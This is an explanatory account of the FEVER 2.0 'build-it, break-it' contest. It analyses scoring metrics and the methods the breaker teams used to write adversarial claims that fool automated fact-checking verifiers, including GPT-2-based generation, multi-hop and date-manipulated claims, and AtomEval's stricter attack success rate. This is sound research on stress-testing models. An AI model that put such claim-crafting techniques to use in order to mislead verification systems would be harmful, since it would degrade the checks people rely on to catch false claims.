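The other teams' scores can only be estimated, because the breakdown leaves out attack types with five or fewer accepted claims. CUNLP would have scored between 53.8% and 57.6%, and NbAuzDrLqg between 44.4% and 51.2%, so the three teams would have finished in the same order.

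Multiplying averages also meant that a team could add easy claims with little effect on its potency. NbAuzDrLqg's hidden set included 18 of the NotEnoughInfo claims that the team had written only to balance its labels. The annotators accepted all of them, and the verifiers answered them correctly 76.39% of the time. Without these claims, the team's raw potency would have been 91.67% instead of 79.66%, but its correctness rate would have fallen from 64.71% to 57.14%. These changes nearly cancel out, so its potency would have risen by less than a percentage point, to 52.38%.

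The correctness rate did not adjust for missing evidence either. A sound claim would still pass the annotators' checks, as the organisers describe them, if the breaker had listed only some of the valid evidence. The official scores are therefore more reliable for ranking the breakers than for measuring how often the verifiers were actually wrong.

### Later ways to measure attacks

Researchers still disagree about what counts as a successful attack. Przybyła, Shvets and Saggion (2024), in *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment*, object to measuring success only by the fall in a system's accuracy. That method needs a limit on how far an attacker may change a text, and they see no clear way to set one across different tasks. It also leaves out how many times the attacker had to query the system, which can determine whether an attack is practical.

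Breakers in FEVER 2.0 could write entirely new claims, and people judged the results, so the task did not need a limit on changes. Its sandbox set the same query cap for every team, but potency did not depend on how many queries a team used. A breaker that found its claims after a few tries could score the same as one that used its full allowance every day.

Cen, Wang and colleagues (2026) examined the problem of faulty claims more closely in *AtomEval*. They had two language models, GPT-4.1 and Mistral-7B, rewrite 400 Refuted claims from FEVER in five styles each. Two verifiers, built on the language models Gemma-7B and BERT, then judged the rewrites. The verifiers received the evidence directly, so the experiment tested only inference, not retrieval.

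The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of correctly refuted claims that the verifier no longer refutes after they are rewritten. This avoids counting errors that no attack caused, but it can credit an attack that changes what the claim says. For example, one claim dated the film *Reign Over Me* to 2010, while the evidence gives 2007. Mistral-7B's rewrite gave the year as 2007 and added that some insiders put the filming in 2005. The verifier stopped refuting the claim, so the attack counted as a success even though the rewrite had removed the false date.

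AtomEval breaks a claim into small statements, each with a subject, a relation, an object and any details that affect its truth, such as a date or a negation. A language model checks whether each statement still follows from the rewritten claim, and separate rules compare details such as dates and quantities. The stricter success rate counts a rewrite only if it misleads the verifier and preserves every original statement. A rewrite can add new material as long as it keeps the original falsehood.

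The results below include styles modelled on TMLab's mixing of facts from different articles and on CUNLP's more complex claims.

| Style of attack | Rewriting model | Verifier | Usual success rate (%) | Stricter success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaving out details | Mistral-7B | Gemma-7B | 78.40 | 0.27 |
| Modelled on TMLab | Mistral-7B | BERT | 58.61 | 14.20 |
| Modelled on TMLab | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 31.12 | 13.29 |
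| Modelled on CUNLP | Mistral-7B | BERT | 90.03 | 15.11 |
| Modelled on CUNLP | GPT-4.1 | BERT | 57.10 | 51.66 |

The fall from 78.40% to 0.27% means that only one of 294 apparent successes preserved the false claim. Because the style consists of weakening or removing the details that make a claim false, this most dramatic result is perhaps less informative than the comparison between the two rewriting models. In the CUNLP style, Mistral-7B seemed far more effective than GPT-4.1 against the BERT verifier, but GPT-4.1 produced more than three times as many valid successes.

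Simple filters did not solve the problem. Cen and colleagues tried two, one keeping only the successful rewrites that a language model rated as similar to the original, and the other keeping only those it rated as fluent. The fluency filter lowered the success rate of Mistral-7B's CUNLP-style attack only from 90.03% to 89.43%. These filters therefore could not have replaced FEVER 2.0's human annotators.

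AtomEval's verdicts matched two experts' labels on 87.50% of 400 claim pairs, but about one in five of the rewrites it accepted was invalid according to the experts. These error rates are small compared with the largest gaps in the table, but they could matter where the two success rates are close.

The stricter success rate resembles the March 2019 version of potency, because both require the same claim to be valid and to cause a failure. But they define validity differently. AtomEval rejects any rewrite that loses the original falsehood, whereas a FEVER 2.0 breaker could change a claim's meaning freely as long as the new claim had the right label. The rewritten *Reign Over Me* claim might have been acceptable in the contest with a different label, but not if the breaker had kept the Refuted label because of a date that the rewrite had removed.

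## How did the winning team make its claims?

TMLab won the breaking phase with 155 claims. A language model called GEM (Generative Enhanced Model) wrote 104 of them, and people wrote the other 51. The verifiers did much worse on the claims that people wrote than on GEM's, although the team's paper presents GEM's claims as the hardest in the contest.

### Adding target words to GPT-2

GEM extends GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 continues a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far, and the program picks one. This gives a user little control over what the model writes, so Niewiński and colleagues gave GEM a second input, a set of target words to use in the next sentence.

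In one of their examples, the text describes the railway stations of two Polish cities, Bydgoszcz and Toruń. The target words include "Portugal", "farmland" and "numerous lakes and forests". GEM's next sentence describes Bydgoszcz as "a medium-sized city in Portugal" with farmland, lakes and forests.

GPT-2 converts each token into a list of numbers, called a representation, and predicts the next token from all the representations so far. TMLab added a second encoder, a network that produces representations of the target words. If $c$ stands for the representations of the context, $t$ for those of the target words and $p$ for those of the text already generated, the two models predict the next token from

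$$\text{GPT-2: } [c;\,p] \qquad\qquad \text{GEM: } [c;\,t;\,p]$$

GPT-2 doesn't have to separate the context from the text it generates, because together they form one continuous passage, but GEM has to distinguish the target words from the passage around them. The team gave the new encoder its own weights and added a learned marker to every context token. The encoder's weights started out random, while the rest of the model started with GPT-2's trained weights so that it would keep what GPT-2 had learned about English. The additions made GEM 70–90% larger than GPT-2.

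### Training on Wikipedia

The team trained GEM on the contest's copy of Wikipedia, about 30 million sentences. For each training example, it chose a sentence at random and took between 20% and 60% of its words as target words. GEM received these words and the preceding sentences, and had to reproduce the chosen sentence and those that followed. The team could also add a few random words that weren't in the sentence, so that GEM would learn to leave out words that didn't fit.

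Niewiński and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of tokens that matched the original text. GPT-2 scored 37% without further training and 43% after training on Wikipedia. GEM started at 3% and reached 47% after one pass through the data and 53% after six. The team had feared that the new parts would destroy what GPT-2 had learned, and took the final score as a sign that they hadn't.

The team estimated that GEM could not do much better than this. In each example the model had to write about five sentences, but the target words came only from the first. If GEM predicted that sentence perfectly and did no better than the retrained GPT-2 on the other four, its accuracy would be

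$$\frac{100\% + 4 \times 43\%}{5} = 54.4\%$$

By the same reasoning, an overall accuracy of 53% implies 93% on the first sentence. The team did not measure accuracy on the first sentence directly, and 93% seems high for a model that received at most 60% of the sentence's words. GEM was larger than GPT-2, so it may also have done slightly better on the other four sentences.

These scores measure how well GEM could imitate Wikipedia, which is a different skill from writing claims that fool a verifier. During training, nearly all the target words belonged in the sentence GEM had to write. To produce claims, the team took the target words from a different article, so GEM had to combine facts that didn't belong together.

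### One claim, from two linked pages

The team assumed that claims combining knowledge from several sources would be hard to check. Its program therefore began with a random Wikipedia page and looked for a second page among the links in the first five sentences. One published example starts from the page of Joseph Cao, a Vietnamese American politician who served in the US House of Representatives from 2009 to 2011.

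The program discarded any linked page whose title shared a word with "Joseph Cao". It also discarded any page whose title was identical to the link's text. This rule probably made the second page harder to find, since several verifiers searched for pages by name. The program then picked "Republican Party (United States)" at random from the remaining pages.

Next it mixed sentences from both pages to form the context. It left out any sentence that linked to the party's page, and also the second sentence of that page, which supplied the target words "the", "party", "named", "dominant", "value" and "during". Finally, it put Cao's name at the end of the context, and GEM continued from there.

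The resulting claim begins "Joseph Cao was elected to Congress in 2009". In its second half, Cao names a number of prominent Republicans to be "the dominant value players during his time in the House". GEM used every target word except "party". The claim sounds like Wikipedia, but its second half has no clear meaning, and 2009 is the year Cao's term began, not necessarily the year he was elected.

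The program then removed claims that

- did not end with a full stop
- had fewer than 30 or more than 200 characters
- contained the marker that GPT-2 uses for the end of a text
- were too similar to the opening sentence of the first page
- contained a number or date that was not on the first page
- contained a word that did not appear anywhere in Wikipedia.

The Cao claim has about 150 characters, and its only number appears on his page. None of these filters checks whether a claim is true or even makes sense. The procedure also didn't use any verifier's answers, so GEM got no feedback on which claims were difficult.

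Another example concerns Remmina, a program for controlling a computer remotely, whose page describes it as software for Linux and similar systems. Using target words from the page on Remote Desktop Protocol, GEM generated a claim that Remmina was a client "for Windows" that "must run as a user on a Linux system".

A verifier could probably refute this claim from Remmina's page alone. To support a claim with several parts, a verifier needs evidence for all of them, but one contradicted detail is enough to refute it. Mixing facts from two pages therefore doesn't guarantee that a claim is multi-hop.

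### Finding out what GEM had claimed

GEM's target input consisted of words, and the team could not request a true or false claim. People had to work out each claim's label after GEM had written it. *Generating Label Cohesive and Well-Formed Adversarial Claims* (Atanasova, Wright and Augenstein, 2020) mistakenly describes GEM as receiving the desired label.

Two linguists labelled the claims independently and agreed on 58.5% of them. The final labels were very uneven:

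| Result | Share of generated claims (%) |
|---|---|
| Refuted | 72.6 |
| NotEnoughInfo | 13.7 |
| Supported | 4.3 |
| Language errors | 9.4 |

The agreement is even weaker than it sounds, because two people who assigned these four results at random, in these proportions, would agree on about 56% of claims. The linguists' first judgements may have been more evenly spread, in which case chance would explain less of their agreement. Even so, many of GEM's claims were evidently hard for people to judge, which is a drawback in a test of verifiers because the right answer may be in doubt.

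Niewiński and colleagues suggest that GEM inherited GPT-2's tendency to make factual errors and that their procedure strengthened it. After deciding on the labels, the team searched Wikipedia by hand for the evidence sentences that Supported and Refuted claims required.

Later attempts to automate this work show how much it mattered. Atanasova and colleagues trained one GPT-2 model per label to write claims, then used another program to discard claims that seemed to have the wrong label. Annotators rated the writing 4.48 out of 5 on average. But the intended labels often differed from the annotators' labels, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy, averaged here over the three labels) of 58.9 out of 100.

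Newer language models also change the meaning of claims when they mix facts. Cen and colleagues tested rewrites modelled on GEM's claims against the Gemma-7B verifier. GPT-4.1 had 62 apparent successes, but half of them no longer contained the original falsehood. For Mistral-7B, the share was nearly nine in ten. TMLab avoided this problem by having linguists label its claims afterwards, so a change in meaning did no harm if they labelled the new claim correctly.

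### The claims that people wrote

The team added 51 human-written claims, almost exactly a third of its submission, to balance the labels. These were probably nearly all of the Supported claims, with GEM generating the Refuted and NotEnoughInfo ones.

The team used several tricks to make true claims difficult.

| Trick | Example |
|---|---|
| Double negation | A statement of the double negation theorem that begins "It is not true that one can falsely say" |
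| Comparison | "Łączka does not lay as close to Siedlce as Żuków" |
| Polysemy (words with several meanings) | "There is a fashion house with a word meaning 'sweet' in its name" |
| Borrowed phrasing | Finding a theory of everything, "which is considered a final theory", is still a challenge |

Each trick affects a different part of a verifier. The fashion house is presumably Dolce & Gabbana, but the claim doesn't name it, so a verifier that searches for names has nothing to look up. To check the comparison, a verifier would need to find two distances and work out which is smaller. The borrowed phrases came from Wikipedia articles unrelated to the claim or its evidence, so they could lead a search to the wrong pages.

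TMLab used negation in true claims, such as "K2 is not the highest mountain in the world". In the FEVER training data, phrases such as "did not" appear mostly in Refuted claims, so a verifier that relied on the wording could find the right evidence and still label a true claim Refuted.

### Which claims did the most damage?

Thorne and colleagues published separate results for two groups of TMLab's accepted claims in the hidden set. The eight verifiers had an average FEVER score of 38.07% on the 44 generated claims and zero on the nine claims with borrowed phrasing, which the organisers call paraphrases. Their wording implies that a program wrote the paraphrases too, but TMLab's paper lists them among the manual examples.

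The counts below, with eight predictions per claim, are calculated from the published percentages and the size of the hidden set.

| Hidden claims from TMLab | Claims | Predictions | Right label | Right label and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generated, accepted | 44 | 352 | 143 | 134 |
| Paraphrases, accepted | 9 | 72 | 31 | 0 |
| Other accepted claims | 14 | 112 | Not published | 0 |
| Rejected claims | 12 | 96 | Not published | 0 |
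| Total | 79 | 632 | | 134 |

TMLab's raw potency of 78.80% means that the verifiers had only 134 successes across the whole set, all on generated claims. They therefore had no successes on the 14 other accepted claims either. These were presumably the team's other human-written claims, and they belonged to attack types with too few claims for the organisers to list.

This makes the result for human-written claims more convincing. If at least one verifier could succeed on a quarter of such claims, a sample of nine would still show no successes about one time in 13, but a sample of 23 would do so only about one time in 750.

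In the organisers' results, the FEVER score of zero belongs to the paraphrases, but later accounts have sometimes credited it to other claims. *Adversarial Attacks Against Automated Fact-Checking*, a survey by Liu, Abuadbba and colleagues (2025), attributes it to GPT-2's mixing of facts.

The gap between 38.07% and zero came from the evidence the verifiers returned. They labelled both kinds of claim about equally well, getting 43.06% of the human-written paraphrases and 40.63% of the generated claims right. But they never returned a complete evidence set for a paraphrase they had labelled correctly, while only nine of the 143 correct labels on generated claims failed to earn a point.

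The mix of labels may explain much of this. The paraphrases were probably all Supported and so required evidence, whereas a verifier could earn a point on many of GEM's claims by answering NotEnoughInfo. Each generated claim also began with the title of a Wikipedia page, which made that page easy to find. For some human-written claims, a verifier may have found a valid sentence but received no credit because TMLab had not listed it as evidence.

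### How much did GEM contribute to the win?

GEM's claims were strong enough to compete without the human-written ones. Scored separately, they would have had a potency of between 55.1% and 61.9%, depending on how many of the 12 rejected claims came from GEM. CUNLP, in second place, had 55.79%, so GEM's claims would have come first unless at least 11 of the 12 were GEM's. That is possible, because most of the rejections were for language errors typical of generated text.

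The human-written claims alone would have had a potency of at least 65.7%. But neither group could have qualified separately, because GEM produced too few Supported claims and the human-written claims were apparently nearly all Supported. GEM mainly supplied two-thirds of the submission at a reasonable difficulty, while the human-written claims raised the average and balanced the labels.

Hidey and colleagues, who wrote CUNLP's claims, concede that GPT-2 was effective but argue that their own method was easier to control and tested more realistic problems. TMLab could choose GEM's words and roughly control the length of its sentences, since fewer target words produced shorter ones. But it could not choose what a claim would test, such as dates or comparisons. It is therefore hard to tell from the high score which weakness caused the verifiers to fail on GEM's claims.

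TMLab also needed its high correctness rate of 84.81% to win. With the same raw potency, it would have fallen behind CUNLP if its correctness rate had been below 70.8%, and at NbAuzDrLqg's rate of 64.71% it would have come third. The team achieved its rate by having linguists label its 155 generated claims and identify those with language errors. CUNLP and the organisers each had 1,000 claims to keep correct, and their rates were within about three and a half points of TMLab's.

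## How did the second-placed team attack reasoning, dates and names?

CUNLP, the Columbia University team, came second with 1,000 claims. It built seven types of attack around problems that human fact-checkers often face but that were rare in FEVER, whereas TMLab had mostly let a language model decide what its claims would say. Hidey and colleagues could therefore report how well each of CUNLP's seven types worked.

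### Gaps in the training data

Professional fact-checkers often have to combine several sources. Checking whether Lesotho is the smallest country in Africa, for instance, requires information about other countries too. FEVER seldom required this, since 83% of the Supported and Refuted claims in its development set needed only one piece of evidence.

Two members of the team had already seen a verifier perform poorly on the remaining claims. In *Team SWEEPer*, Hidey and Diab (2018) describe their entry in the first FEVER contest and group its results by the number of evidence sentences each claim needed.

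| Evidence sentences needed | Found the right pages (%) | Found the complete evidence (%) | Gave the right label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 86 | 74 |
| 2 | 26 | 17 | 65 |
| 3 or more | 14 | 3 | 73 |

Most of the loss came from page retrieval, especially when the evidence was on two different pages. When the system had the right pages, it found around 60% of the evidence for two-sentence claims. Its label accuracy hardly fell as it found less of the evidence. In the hardest group, which contained few claims, it labelled 73% correctly but found complete evidence for only 3%, so it must have judged most of those claims from partial evidence or from their wording.

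The development set also had few claims containing dates, at only 17.81%. The team ran three verifiers, Athene, UCLMR and UNC, and looked at the claims on which they disagreed. The most frequent kinds of names and figures in these claims were numerical or temporal, such as percentages, sums of money, quantities and dates. This is weak evidence that numbers caused the errors, because the paper doesn't give their frequency in claims on which the verifiers agreed.

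More generally, the team attacked names and wording because a verifier has to match the words in a claim to those in the evidence, and small changes of wording had already misled programs in similar tasks, such as question answering.

### Claims that combine several facts

A program made the **conjunction** claims by joining two development claims about the same subject with a word such as "and". The new claim was Supported if both originals were Supported, Refuted if at least one was Refuted, and NotEnoughInfo otherwise. For example, "Janet Leigh was from New York and was an author" is NotEnoughInfo, because her page has evidence that she was an author but doesn't mention New York. A verifier needs only one page to check such a claim.

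The team wrote the **multi-hop** claims by hand so that a verifier would need two Wikipedia pages. They chose a claim whose evidence mentioned a person or thing with its own page, then added a detail that could be checked on that page. For example, to label "Goosebumps was directed by Rob Letterman the person who co-wrote Shark Tale" as Supported, a verifier needs the film's page for the first half and Letterman's page for the second.

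That claim names Letterman, but another describes the director of *The Nice Guys* only as "a Danish screenwriter known for the film Lethal Weapon". A verifier has to find the film's page to identify the director, Shane Black, before it can look for his page. Hidey and colleagues don't give a formula for labelling multi-hop claims, but, as with conjunctions, one false detail is enough to refute the whole claim.

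The team also wrote the **additional unverifiable propositions** by hand. They added to each claim a phrase for which Wikipedia had no evidence, so the label was always NotEnoughInfo. For example, they could add "born in Seattle" to "Duff McKagan is an American citizen". McKagan was born in Seattle, but the label depends only on what the contest's copy of Wikipedia contains. A verifier fails if it finds good evidence for the original claim and overlooks the addition.

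### Dates and the order of events

For **date manipulation**, a program looked for claims containing "in" followed by a date and made seven versions of each. It could turn "in 2001" into "4 years before 2005", "before 2008" or "in the first decade of the 21st century".

The arithmetic version means the same as the original, so the label stays the same. The other two cover a longer period, which can make a false claim true. If something happened in 2005, for example, changing "in 2001" to "before 2008" would make the claim true. Hidey and colleagues don't explain how their program dealt with such cases. Their published example changes "in 2009" to "before 2010". The new claim, that *Artpop* was Lady Gaga's second consecutive number-one record before 2010, is still Refuted because she only began planning the album in 2011.

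The **multi-hop temporal** claims required comparing dates on different pages. A program searched Wikipedia for sentences stating that somebody was, for example, the first governor of a place with its own page. A person then checked the dates on both pages, and wrote and labelled a claim about the order of events. One claim was that the Indiana Territory's first governor "lived long enough to see it become a state". It is Supported because William Henry Harrison died in 1841 and Indiana became a state in 1816. A verifier has to identify Harrison, find both dates and recognise that it needs to compare them.

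Some claims of this type were less demanding. "Lisa Murkowski's father resigned from the Senate after serving as Senator" needs two pages of evidence but no dates, because nobody can resign from a seat without having held it.

### Ambiguous names and changed words

The **ambiguous entity** claims used names shared by several people or things. The team took development claims whose subject led to a Wikipedia disambiguation page, which lists the pages a name could refer to, and wrote a new claim about one of the alternatives. For example, "Kate Hudson is a left wing political activist" is Supported by a British campaigner's page, but a verifier might retrieve only the American actress's page.

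All 46 of these claims were Supported. The team doesn't say why, but Refuted versions would have been harder to label, because one Kate Hudson who fits the description is enough to support the claim, while refuting it would mean ruling out every person with that name.

For **lexical substitution**, a program replaced words with synonyms or with more general or more specific terms, such as "chief" for "leader". It used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly altered the claims and kept the versions that best misled a model the team had trained on FEVER claims and their correct evidence. People then removed claims that were ungrammatical or whose original label no longer fitted.

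One example is "The Last Song began shooting on Monday June 14th 2009", where "shooting" replaced "filming" in the original claim. The claim is Refuted because filming began on June 15. If a verifier gets it wrong, the cause could be the new word or the one-day difference in the dates, which was already in the original claim.

### Which attacks worked?

The table gives the raw potency of each type, with the number of claims in brackets.

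| Attack | How the team made it | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conjunction | Automatically | None | 55% (54) | 63% (75) |
| Multi-hop | By hand | 88% (100) | 93% (88) | 50% (99) |
| Additional unverifiable proposition | By hand | None | None | 50% (50) |
| Date manipulation | Automatically | 59% (49) | 80% (129) | 46% (80) |
| Multi-hop temporal | By hand | 98% (46) | 98% (5) | 29% (4) |
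| Ambiguous entity | By hand | 50% (46) | None | None |
| Lexical substitution | Automatically, then checked by hand | 70% (92) | 70% (57) | 38% (25) |

The average of these figures, weighted by the number of claims, is 67.9%, close to CUNLP's official raw potency of 68.51%. The table covers 999 claims. The paper's text lists 417 with multiple propositions, 313 about time and 270 with lexical variation, which matches the table to within one claim only if the lexical variation count includes the 50 unverifiable propositions.

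The same verifiers failed on 41.66% of ordinary FEVER claims, so a potency of 50% for ambiguous names is only a modest increase. The multi-hop results are much further above that failure rate. The 98% figure for Supported multi-hop temporal claims is reasonably well established, but the Refuted and NotEnoughInfo figures are based on five and four claims respectively.

With date manipulation, the verifiers failed much more often on Refuted claims than on Supported ones. A verifier that matched the rest of the sentence and ignored the date would produce this pattern, because it would label the claim Supported whether or not the date was right. In the organisers' earlier trial, Thorne and colleagues found a similar bias in one verifier, Athene, which labelled most of the claims altered by their rules as Supported.

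### Why were NotEnoughInfo claims easier?

Across all seven types, average raw potency was about 75% for Supported claims, 78% for Refuted claims and 51% for NotEnoughInfo claims. Much of this gap arises because the FEVER score requires evidence for Supported and Refuted claims but not for NotEnoughInfo claims.

The effect can be large, as the 2018 system's results show. Hidey and Diab report that it labelled only 50% of NotEnoughInfo claims correctly, compared with 65% of claims that needed two sentences of evidence. But every correct NotEnoughInfo answer earned a point, while the system could score on at most 17% of the two-sentence claims, because it found complete evidence for only that share.

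Poor retrieval can help with NotEnoughInfo claims. Suppose a verifier finds the page of a film but not the page of its director. If the claim is Supported and needs both pages, the verifier fails whatever label it gives. If the claim is NotEnoughInfo, the verifier may choose the right label only because it missed the second page. Papelo gained points this way on the organisers' reworded claims.

The organisers, Thorne and colleagues, also report results that point to missing evidence. On the multi-hop claims that annotators accepted, the average label accuracy was 51.64%, but the FEVER score was only 31.54%.

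Conjunctions were an exception because their NotEnoughInfo versions were harder than the Refuted ones (63% against 55%). A verifier can refute a conjunction with evidence against only one half, and that evidence is on a single page. In a NotEnoughInfo conjunction, one half may be well supported, as with Janet Leigh's career as an author. A verifier that finds this support is likely to answer Supported.

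### A thousand varied claims against 155

CUNLP finished behind TMLab mainly because its raw potency was lower. Matching TMLab's correctness rate of 84.81% would have raised CUNLP's potency only from 55.79% to 58.10%. At its own correctness rate, CUNLP would have needed a raw potency of just over 82% to win.

The requirement for balanced labels hurt CUNLP but doesn't explain its whole gap with TMLab. Without any NotEnoughInfo claims, CUNLP's raw potency would have been about 76%, still below the 78.80% that TMLab achieved with all three labels. CUNLP also submitted many conjunctions, altered dates and word substitutions that were only moderately difficult.

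Potency is an average, so a team gained nothing by submitting more claims. Counting faulty claims, the average verifier failed on about 343 of CUNLP's hidden claims and 62 of TMLab's. CUNLP's set was probably more useful for repairing a verifier, since it had many more examples and each came with a description of what it tested.

The team wanted its claims to resemble those that people check in news articles, speeches and debates. Checking such claims does involve combining sources and comparing dates, but most of the team's claims were edited FEVER claims, and few journalists would write "4 years before 2005" to mean 2001. Hidey and colleagues also list kinds of claim that their attacks left out, including those about causes, relative sizes and personal experience.

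### Were CUNLP's best 200 claims better than its rivals'?

Hidey and colleagues argue that their "top 200" claims, from the two multi-hop types, had much higher potency than the small sets of TMLab and NbAuzDrLqg. The figures they cite cover only Supported and Refuted claims. The table lists 239 such claims, with an average raw potency of 92%, compared with 78.80% for TMLab and 79.66% for NbAuzDrLqg.

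This compares CUNLP's most successful claims, chosen after the results were known, with everything its rivals submitted. It also leaves out the NotEnoughInfo claims that the contest required. Including the NotEnoughInfo versions of the same two types lowers CUNLP's average to about 79%, level with both rivals.

CUNLP's rivals could make similar selections. Without the claims that Kim and Allan added only to balance their labels, NbAuzDrLqg's raw potency would have been 91.67%, almost the same as that of CUNLP's selection. The verifiers also scored zero on 38 accepted claims that NbAuzDrLqg generated from a template, and on nine of TMLab's human-written claims. CUNLP's best claims were therefore not clearly harder than its rivals' best, but it had 239 of them, more than either rival's whole submission.

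CUNLP might have won with a small set that followed the rules, depending on the claim types it chose. It could have submitted 67 claims for each label, using both multi-hop types for Supported and Refuted, and conjunctions for NotEnoughInfo. At the published rates, these 201 claims would have had a raw potency of about 84%. Applying CUNLP's overall correctness rate reduces that to a potency of about 68%, just above TMLab's 66.83%. Using multi-hop claims for NotEnoughInfo as well would have given about 65%, leaving CUNLP in second place.

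The estimate assumes that annotators would have accepted these types of claim as often as the rest, and the margin is too small to be sure of the result. But the team could have chosen such a set before the deadline by submitting one type at a time to the sandbox to see which were hardest.

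## What did the hand-written, one-label and rule-based attacks test?

Kim and Allan, who competed as team NbAuzDrLqg, finished third with 203 claims. They generated 100 of them from a template with a program and wrote the rest by hand. They suspected that FEVER's annotators, who worked from randomly chosen sentences, had mostly written claims that a verifier could check in similar ways. For instance, if a Wikipedia sentence states the same thing as the claim, the right label is nearly always Supported. Kim and Allan looked for exceptions to such patterns.

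| Attack | Source of the difficulty | Supported | Refuted | NotEnoughInfo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityLess | The claim doesn't name the page with the evidence | 1 | 7 | 2 |
| EntityLinking | The claim and the evidence use different names for the same thing | 8 | 1 | 0 |
| SubsetNum | The claim names only two of the three pages needed | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Controversy | One sentence reports a statement and the next denies it | 0 | 10 | 0 |
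| NotClear | Wikipedia describes the matter as uncertain | 0 | 0 | 34 |
| FiniteSet | A word such as "last" rules out later events | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| Balancing claims | None intended | 0 | 0 | 30 |

EntityLess, EntityLinking and SubsetNum made the evidence hard to find. Controversy, NotClear and FiniteSet tested whether a verifier could read it precisely.

### Claims that hide their evidence

One EntityLess claim is "No university has more than 5 alumni who became U.S. presidents". Harvard's page refutes it with a count of eight, but a system has only common words from the claim, such as "university" and "alumni", to search with. Most EntityLess claims are Refuted, perhaps because a single counterexample can refute such a claim, while supporting it would mean checking every university.

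For EntityLinking, the team replaced a name in the evidence with a less familiar one. The claim "Kanha Tiger Reserve has a significant population of swamp deer" is Supported because the reserve has many barasingha, and another sentence explains that barasingha are also called swamp deer. Kim and Allan expected neural networks to have learned other names for well-known things during training, so they chose obscure ones.

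SubsetNum made up half of the submission. One example is "The area of Nerva, Spain is larger than the area of Madhya Pradesh". To refute it, a verifier needs three sentences from three pages:

- Nerva is a town in the Spanish province of Huelva.
- The province of Huelva has an area of 10,148 km².
- The Indian state of Madhya Pradesh has an area of 308,252 km².

A town can't be larger than the province that contains it, so

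$$\text{area(Nerva)} \le \text{area(Huelva)} = 10{,}148 < 308{,}252 = \text{area(Madhya Pradesh)}$$

A verifier can find the pages on Nerva and Madhya Pradesh by searching for names in the claim. But the claim doesn't mention the province of Huelva, and the sentence with the province's area reads only "Its area is 10,148 km2". The verifier has to get the name Huelva from the sentence about Nerva before it can search for the province. Searching for Spain doesn't help, because Spain is larger than Madhya Pradesh.

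This reasoning can show that one place is smaller than another, but not that it is larger, because a tiny town can lie in a huge province. The team's program extracted regions, their locations and their areas from Wikipedia, then generated equal numbers of true and false comparisons.

In the sandbox, the team tried a similar claim, which compared the populations of Indonesia and Abu Al-Khaseeb, a town in Iraq. The evidence for Iraq's population was a sentence about religion, which mentions that around 95% of the country's 37 million citizens are Muslims. A verifier would have to recognise 37 million as the country's population.

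Kim and Allan describe SubsetNum as a test of retrieval, while the official report by Thorne and colleagues lists arithmetic attacks among the tests of inference. Both descriptions fit, because a verifier has to find all three sentences and then compare the numbers. All eight verifiers had a FEVER score of zero on the accepted claims of this type, but that score doesn't show which step failed.

### Claims that need precise reading

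A Controversy claim repeats something that Wikipedia reports and then denies. The team's example is "September Dossier revealed the fact that Iraq had reconstituted its nuclear weapons programme". Wikipedia's page on the dossier, a British government document, includes this allegation, but the next sentence states that all of the dossier's allegations have since proved false. A verifier that uses only the first of these sentences will probably answer Supported, but the correct label is Refuted.

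The label depends on the words "revealed the fact that". If the claim said that the dossier "alleged" it, the first sentence would be enough to support the claim. In his doctoral thesis, *Evidence-based verification and correction of textual claims*, Thorne (2022) notes that FEVER's annotators were told to avoid factives, expressions such as "reveal" that imply that what follows is true. So the verifiers had probably seen few such claims in training.

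FiniteSet relies on what a word such as "last" implies. Wikipedia describes Michael Manning, hanged in April 1954, as the twenty-ninth and last person executed in the Republic of Ireland. This supports the team's example claim that nobody has been executed there since 1960, yet Kim and Allan give its label as Refuted. This could be a slip in the paper or a mistake in the submitted claim.

### Which claims did the annotators accept?

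Kim and Allan's paper lists the annotators' verdicts on 101 claims and a correctness rate for each type, but most of the rates are in the wrong rows. The copy on their university's website has the same error. The last column below gives the rates recalculated from the counts.

| Attack | Claims | Accepted | Published rate (%) | Recalculated rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EntityLess | 5 | 2 | 60 | 40 |
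| EntityLinking | 5 | 3 | 57 | 60 |
| SubsetNum | 47 | 36 | 40 | 77 |
| Controversy | 7 | 4 | 20 | 57 |
| NotClear | 20 | 3 | 15 | 15 |
| FiniteSet | 5 | 1 | 77 | 20 |
| Balancing claims | 12 | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Total | 101 | 61 | Not given | 60 |

The counts are probably right, because they match the paper's statement that 25.7% of the claims had a wrong label and 22.8% were ungrammatical, with some having both faults. By these counts, SubsetNum, the hardest part of the submission, was mostly sound and FiniteSet was mostly faulty, the reverse of what the published rates suggest.

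The 60.4% total differs from the official correctness rate of 64.71%, apparently because the two figures cover different halves of the submission. The official rate matches 66 accepted claims out of 102 in the hidden set, which leaves exactly 101 claims in the half released to fixers. The team's 30 balancing claims also fit this explanation, since 12 appear in its own table and 18 in the organisers' results for the hidden set. Over both halves, the annotators accepted 127 of 203 claims, or 62.6%.

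### Does "not clear" mean NotEnoughInfo?

The annotators considered the label wrong in 17 of the 20 NotClear claims and also found eight of those 17 ungrammatical. One was the claim about Arnold Droz-Farny's theorem. According to Wikipedia, it is not clear whether he had a proof of it.

There is a good case for the team's label, NotEnoughInfo. In the original FEVER guidelines, Thorne and colleagues told annotators to ask whether the evidence gave them stronger reason to believe the claim or disbelieve it. A sentence saying that nobody is sure gives no stronger reason for either. The researchers' cautious approach to "Shakira is Canadian" also supports this label.

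But under the same guidelines, annotators were to choose NotEnoughInfo if other public sources might settle a claim, and to flag the claim as unsuitable if no public source could, for example because it was vague or personal. The researchers excluded 6.63% of the original claims as too vague or ambiguous. If historians don't know whether Droz-Farny had a proof, the claim arguably should be flagged as unsuitable rather than given one of the three labels.

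The annotators may instead have taken the doubt about the proof as a reason to disbelieve the claim and considered it Refuted. Thorne explains that FEVER's labels don't require strict logical proof, only what a reader might reasonably conclude from the evidence, and readers can differ about a sentence like this one. Kim and Allan's table lists only grammar and labels as reasons for rejection, so it doesn't show which explanation is correct.

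People disagreed about ordinary FEVER claims too. When five annotators each labelled the same 7,506 claims, their agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. The NotEnoughInfo label is especially hard to check because an annotator has to establish that Wikipedia contains no evidence either way.

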